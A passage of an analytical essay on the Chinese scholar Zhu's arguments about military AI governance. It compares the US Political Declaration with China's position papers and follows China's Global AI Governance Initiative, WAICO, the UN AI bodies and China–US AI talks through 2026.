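This reversal weakens one of the reasons Zhu and Su gave in 2023, that the United States wanted to write the norms first. A government with that aim would probably not have let its own initiative lapse when more than 50 states were supporting it. Their suspicion that strong states want to protect their lead fits the present administration better, since it objected to the UN resolution on the grounds that outside control would burden American forces and stifle innovation.

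Zhu is not known to have commented publicly on the Declaration itself. The 2023 report does not name it, although it quotes a remark that a Pentagon official made to Defense One while promoting it. Zhu's likely view therefore has to be inferred. In the 2021 report on military AI, Zhu suggested that China and the United States discuss each other's official documents, including China's position paper and the Pentagon's ethical principles. The Declaration draws on those principles, so Zhu might well see it as another document to discuss with the Americans. Nothing Zhu has written shows whether Zhu thinks China should endorse it.

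### How the Chinese texts compare

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out the country's position in its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), a little over a year before the Declaration. The ministry restated and revised this position for the UN in *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025). Neither text creates legal obligations.

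| Subject | Political Declaration, 2023 | China, 2021 | China, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal reviews and similar steps | New weapons must comply with the laws of war | Military AI must comply with the laws of war |
| People's role | Responsible human chain of command; safeguards such as deactivation | Human control of weapons, with suspension possible at any time | Human control of weapons; people bear final responsibility |
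| Testing | Rigorous, over the whole life of a system | Better risk assessment; no premature use | A testing system based on levels of risk |
| Training | Users learn a system's limits | Necessary training for operators | Training on AI for personnel |
| Bias | Minimise it where unintended | No provision | No provision |
| Military advantage | No limit | No pursuit of absolute advantage | No pursuit of absolute advantage |
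| Spread of weapons | No provision | Reduce the risk | Reduce the risk |
| Where to make rules | Talks among endorsing states, with outreach to others | A universal regime based on broad consensus | Inclusive talks, with support for the UN's role |
| Access to technology | No provision | Help for developing countries; no man-made barriers | Cooperation on capacity-building |

The US-backed and Chinese texts have much in common on law, human responsibility, testing and training. Both use the word "responsible". In 2021, China asked major countries to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Most of the Chinese provisions also concern conduct, so regulating conduct is not a uniquely American idea.

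The Declaration is more specific about engineering, covering audits, defined uses and the monitoring of systems that keep learning. China's 2021 wording is stricter about stopping a weapon. It requires that people be able to suspend the weapon at any time, whereas the Declaration mentions deactivation only as one example of a safeguard. In its 2025 submission, China did not repeat the demand for suspension or its earlier objections to "drawing ideological lines" and overstretching the idea of national security.

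The Declaration deals with how an army builds and uses AI, and accepts that states will pursue the technology for defence. The main difference is that China also wants states not to pursue it for "absolute military advantage". This demand is relevant to the security dilemma, because a careful, well-tested system can frighten a neighbour at least as much as a careless one.

But China has not said at what point an advantage becomes absolute, or how anyone would check. The principle also requires little of China as long as the United States is ahead. China reserves the right to develop "advanced weapon systems" and strengthen its legitimate defence, and any government can describe its weapons in those terms. So far the principle has been more useful for criticising Washington. China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Jiang Bin,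 a spokesperson for China's defence ministry, condemned the pursuit of "absolute military dominance" through AI when asked about American operations in Venezuela and Iran.

### Disclosure and Chinese AI ethics

The Pentagon official whom Zhu and Su quote complained that neither China nor Russia had publicly explained how it ensured its military AI worked safely and as intended. According to Defense One, the Americans hoped the Declaration would highlight a contrast with the "more opaque policies" of those two countries. This supports Zhu and Su's view that Washington was promoting an image as well as a set of rules.

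In response to the complaint, they concede that the US military made rules sooner than other countries, including US allies, because the United States has more advanced technology, more experience of managing it and more use of it in combat. They say that American officials deliberately ignore this when accusing China of secrecy, and that such accusations stigmatise China along ideological lines and make cooperation harder.

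This explains why China might have had fewer rules in 2023, but not why it published so little about the procedures it did have. Zhu and Su name no Chinese test or review that would answer the official. Two years later, China told the UN that countries should establish testing based on levels of risk, but it did not describe any testing by its own army.

The Declaration would not have forced China to reveal much, though. Steene and Jenks explain that its transparency paragraph concerns a country's own defence staff and does not require that outsiders be able to inspect a system. Each signatory also decides what information about its progress is "appropriate" to publish. The openness sought in the American complaint therefore went beyond what the US-backed Declaration guaranteed.

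In *China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice* (2022), Qiao-Franco and Zhu explain how China arrives at its ideas about AI ethics. They describe a fairly stable group of people from government, universities and companies, which the government brings together and leads. They call it a "community of practice", meaning people who learn from one another by working on the same problems. Through this work, members revise their views of which risks matter.

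Chinese academics can supply the ideas and even the wording for AI law, but the state decides when to act. Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025), in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, use the 2022 article to describe Chinese policy as "prudent but accommodative", meaning that the state gives companies room to develop AI and introduces rules as problems appear. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a revised model AI law in March 2024, and the government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both included a draft law. Officials then gave priority to the economy and delayed the law.

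Zhu's career in state-funded research fits this description, as does some of Zhu's language. Qiao-Franco and van Beek find that other Chinese academics also complain of Western "stigmatisation", and many of them recommend looking for partners in the Global South instead.

The German think tank MERICS accepts that concern in China about AI ethics is genuine, but warns European policymakers to treat the government's rhetoric with great caution, because Beijing also uses AI for mass surveillance and ethnic profiling. Qiao-Franco and Zhu describe how civilian officials, academics and companies influence ethical policy in general, but their description offers little information about how the Chinese army tests an AI weapon or who can stop its deployment.

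## China's Global AI Governance Initiative, the UN and China–US talks

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of investment abroad. The Initiative is a short statement of principles for AI in general. Its one sentence on military use calls for countries, especially major powers, to take a prudent and responsible attitude to developing and using military AI. China had used almost the same words in its 2021 position paper.

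Most of the text concerns relations between strong and weak countries. Under it, all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. Anyone who supplies AI to another country should respect its sovereignty and obey its laws, and nobody should use AI to manipulate opinion or interfere in another country's politics. China also opposes exclusive groups, ideological dividing lines and attempts to cut countries off from the AI supply chain. The text does not name the countries responsible, but American limits on chip sales to China fit the description.

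The remaining principles include testing graded by risk, human control of AI, protection of personal data and ethical review. The Initiative also calls for developing countries to have a greater say in global rules. China supports discussing an international body for AI governance within the UN, but the Initiative does not specify the body's powers.

### The case for wide participation

Zhu argued for this kind of rule-making before the Initiative existed. In 2022 Zhu and Chen called for "true multilateralism", based on wide consultation and shared benefits. They criticised the United States' "small yard with high fence" policy, which places strict controls on selected technologies.

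On 10 October 2023, about a week before the Initiative appeared, Zhu commented on the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto, where Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, had said that the G7 was completing a code of conduct for AI under its Hiroshima AI Process. Zhu conceded that a few countries can draft norms quickly, but wrote that they would never produce a broadly representative consensus. Countries that make little use of the internet gain less from AI, and those that lag in the technology have less say over its rules. In an interview after the Initiative's launch, he described this pattern as "the strong go first and set the law", with weaker countries left to follow.

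Research from outside China supports both halves of this argument. In a New York University policy brief, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) accept that the G7 and similar bodies can move faster on technical standards. They also report that 118 countries are excluded from existing international AI governance initiatives, and that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hub. American and Chinese companies run over 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. This last figure places China among the strong, so Zhu's warning about rules written by the strong should apply to Chinese drafts too.

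In November 2023 Zhu told the state news agency Xinhua that a lack of international consensus was one of the hardest parts of governing AI. He thinks the Initiative helps with this problem. He said that China had provided "important public goods" for discussing it, and that the Initiative strengthens the voice of developing countries and ensures them fair rights, opportunities and rules. Tsinghua University's *Industry experts call for AI governance, cooperation* (2023) carries the interview.

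Zhu seems to use "public good" as Chinese diplomats do, for something a major power provides to the rest of the world. In economics, the term means something that anyone can use without leaving less for others, such as a lighthouse. Any published set of principles meets that definition, including the G7's code of conduct, since any government can quote it in a negotiation. Zhu's claim about rights, opportunities and rules closely follows the Initiative's last paragraph, which says countries should have all three equally. He is therefore endorsing the text more than giving an independent reason to think it will work.

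One objection to the Initiative is that it is general and non-binding, so no government has to change anything because of it. Its sentence on military AI forbids no weapon and requires no test, and every army would claim to meet its call for prudence. Another objection is that the Initiative serves China's diplomacy. China would gain from a world without exclusive groups or supply-chain restrictions, since the United States is trying to keep it from buying advanced chips. This objection is less damaging, because a proposal can benefit both its author and poorer countries.

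The Initiative would have states make rules gradually and by consensus, which creates a further difficulty. Consensus protects weak countries from having rules imposed on them, but it also lets a strong country refuse any limit, as Russia did at the CCW in November 2026. Zhu's press pieces recommend general consensus without discussing this drawback.

### The new organisation in Shanghai

In July 2025 China published an action plan for global AI governance and proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025) presented WAICO to the UN that September as a response to calls from the Global South. He said China still regarded the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI and hoped WAICO and the UN's new bodies would reinforce each other.

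Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026. The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai and commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia. António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

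The clearest benefit for developing countries so far is Xi's promise of 5,000 AI training places over five years. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) mentions the promise and describes WAICO as a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system. Zhu recommended training in 2023, along with help with infrastructure, joint research and trade.

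WAICO fits his views on rule-making less well. The Initiative referred to a body discussed within the UN, but China founded WAICO outside it. Its 29 members make up about 15% of the UN's membership and are fewer than the states that had endorsed the American Political Declaration by March 2024. By the standard Zhu applied to the G7, WAICO is not yet broadly representative either, though it includes many poorer countries that the G7 leaves out. It could meet that standard if many more governments join and have a real part in writing its rules.

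Americans may also see WAICO as a rival bloc. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of CISS writes that some in Washington interpret it as China's answer to Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on technology supply chains.

### The UN's civilian bodies

The UN comes closer to the participation Zhu wants. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which reviews evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners meet once a year. Camelli and de Mooij trace these bodies to a 2021 report by Guterres and a UN expert group's advice in 2024. China supported both bodies, but the plan for them did not start with its Initiative.

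Wide participation has limited the Global Dialogue's authority. It lasts two days and does not negotiate treaties. It received no new money from the UN's regular budget, so it depends on voluntary contributions and the help of existing organisations. The UN scheduled the first session for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for May 2027. Six months before the first, Camelli and de Mooij warned against letting it become two days of scripted national statements. They wanted governments to use the first two sessions to prepare a framework agreement, with annexes on topics such as testing advanced models and access to computing power.

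The Chinese scholars Jiang and Jiang (2026), in *The United Nations as the “Main Channel” for Global Artificial Intelligence Governance*, find that the UN is building its role quickly but faces internal constraints and outside challenges. One outside challenge is American opposition. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

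So far, this has produced more soft rules and more places to discuss them, the imbalance that Zhu and Chen complained about in 2022. The panel and the Dialogue deal only with civilian AI. Zhu's most practical proposals about armies are for the governments of China and the United States.

### The case for talks with Washington

In the December 2021 report, Zhu argues that military AI deepens the China–US security dilemma, and quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary. Work said that the United States would not hand lethal decisions to machines, but would have to reconsider if rivals such as China and Russia proved more willing to do so. Each side's restraint therefore depends on what it believes about the other, and a false belief can end that restraint. This is a good reason for the two governments to talk, whichever is more at fault.

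Zhu makes three proposals:

- **Agreed restraint.** The two countries should quickly set limits on developing, deploying and using military AI. Zhu notes that most expert schemes would forbid machines that evolve by themselves and attack people, and would keep AI out of nuclear weapons.
- **Official talks.** The governments should add military AI to their dialogue, ideally through a dedicated channel, and explain their policy documents to each other.
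- **A shared glossary.** Scholars should compile a list of AI terms in both languages, as they had done for nuclear security. Zhu saw this as possible even if official talks proved politically too difficult.

Zhu's proposal on restraint is uneven because it names nothing that China would have to give up. He asks the United States to stop looking for ways to put AI into offensive weapons, and criticises it for turning AI from cyber defence towards cyberattack. He offers China's own account of its nuclear forces, which stresses safety and the training of personnel, as a possible model.

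The glossary made the most progress. The former diplomat Fu Ying and the retired American general John Allen started the dialogue between CISS and Brookings. Its working group on terminology had agreed on 25 terms by April 2024, Xiao and Zhu report. The two sides met twice a year even when relations were at their worst, holding in-person meetings in third countries. Because there were few real cases of military AI to study, they discussed hypothetical ones, including autonomous weapons, machines in space and the deep ocean, and large AI models that advise commanders in battle.

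The experts still disagreed about how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence. A simple rule-following weapon can act without supervision, while a sophisticated one can leave every decision to a person. The disagreement is serious because if a treaty restricts one property and a government understands it as the other, the two sides will count different weapons. Xiao and Zhu therefore suggest classifying weapons by their levels of both autonomy and intelligence. By June 2026 the dialogue had reached its fourteenth round and each side had published three reports on terminology, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

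### Official talks since 2024

Xiao and Zhu wrote just before the first official China–US talks on AI. They expected the governments to prefer discussing general AI governance over military AI, because trust was low, the technology had both civilian and military uses, and an American election was approaching.

The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, writes in the 2026 collection that they covered the risks of AI, global governance and other matters of mutual concern. This matches Xiao and Zhu's forecast, but the two had underestimated what Xi and Joe Biden could settle between themselves. Six months after the talks, the leaders agreed on a military principle, that nuclear weapons should always remain under human control.

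The agreement partly matches a March 2023 proposal by Zhu and colleagues that the two countries discuss keeping AI out of nuclear command altogether. The leaders' principle is narrower, since a person can control a weapon while relying on AI for warnings or advice. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic and thinks some uses may be beneficial. He suggests breaking the process into steps and agreeing on the steps at which AI would be too dangerous. This seems more practical than a complete ban, although both governments would have to disclose something about systems they keep secret.

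At the REAIM summit in Seoul in 2024, China objected to a passage on human control of nuclear weapons, but later that year it accepted a similar principle in direct talks with Washington. This is some evidence that two governments can agree on a matter that a larger meeting fails to settle, though the REAIM passage was also worded more broadly.

No official AI talks followed for more than two years. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by a US president in nine years according to Fudan University (2026), and agreed with Xi to resume the talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first meeting of the new dialogue took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States. At their Washington summit later that month, the two leaders endorsed the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

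Such a channel could reduce the danger from speed that Zhu described in 2021. Xiao points out that a false warning or an unintended cyberattack by an AI system could look deliberate, and that a government might have little time to find out whether it was. However, Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

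The glossary also became unexpectedly relevant because the two governments used different names for AI when describing the same agreement. The White House announced that both countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's list of results, published by Xinhua as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents".

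Military matters remained largely separate from AI. The Chinese list includes a planned memorandum between the two armed forces on crisis prevention and communication, but does not connect it with AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the Shenzhen meeting, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the AI dialogue to cover testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command.

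Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans would be involved in "any military decisions", and then that no "major military operation" would start without a human. The second version is much narrower, because drones could choose their own targets without breaking the agreement once a commander had launched an operation.

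Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says the two countries will draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", but applies the phrase to the whole relationship, including trade and drug control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that, more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding on military AI would work.

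The official talks Zhu proposed have only partly happened. China and the United States have resumed their AI dialogue, but they have no known channel devoted to military AI. Their leaders have accepted broad principles of human control without saying which systems the principles cover or how either side could verify compliance.

### Two powers and everyone else

Zhu's support for these talks is in tension with his criticism of the G7. Two governments represent the world even less than seven do, and the three proposals of 2021 give other countries no role. An unfriendly reader could conclude that Zhu objects to small groups when China is not in them.

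Xiao and Zhu gave a better explanation in 2024. They wrote that talks between the two leading AI powers can reduce dangers to both and provide insights for building international norms and institutions. On this reading, what a group tries to decide matters more than its size. China and the United States can limit their own forces and arrange how to contact each other in a crisis without anyone else's consent. A rule for all countries needs all countries to take part, and the two powers may bring ideas to that discussion but should not settle it in advance. Zhu never states this division explicitly, but it makes his positions consistent.

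Sun reasons similarly. He denies that China and the United States want to form a "G2" to run AI governance, and proposes that they ask Britain, France and Russia to accept the nuclear principle and then take it to the UN. But the two powers would still be writing a text and inviting others to join, which is close to what Zhu and Su criticised in the OECD. Asking other nuclear powers to accept a limit that China and the United States have already accepted is easier to defend than writing rules for countries that had no part in the drafting. The same method would be much harder to defend for civilian AI, where almost every country has an interest and most have little power.
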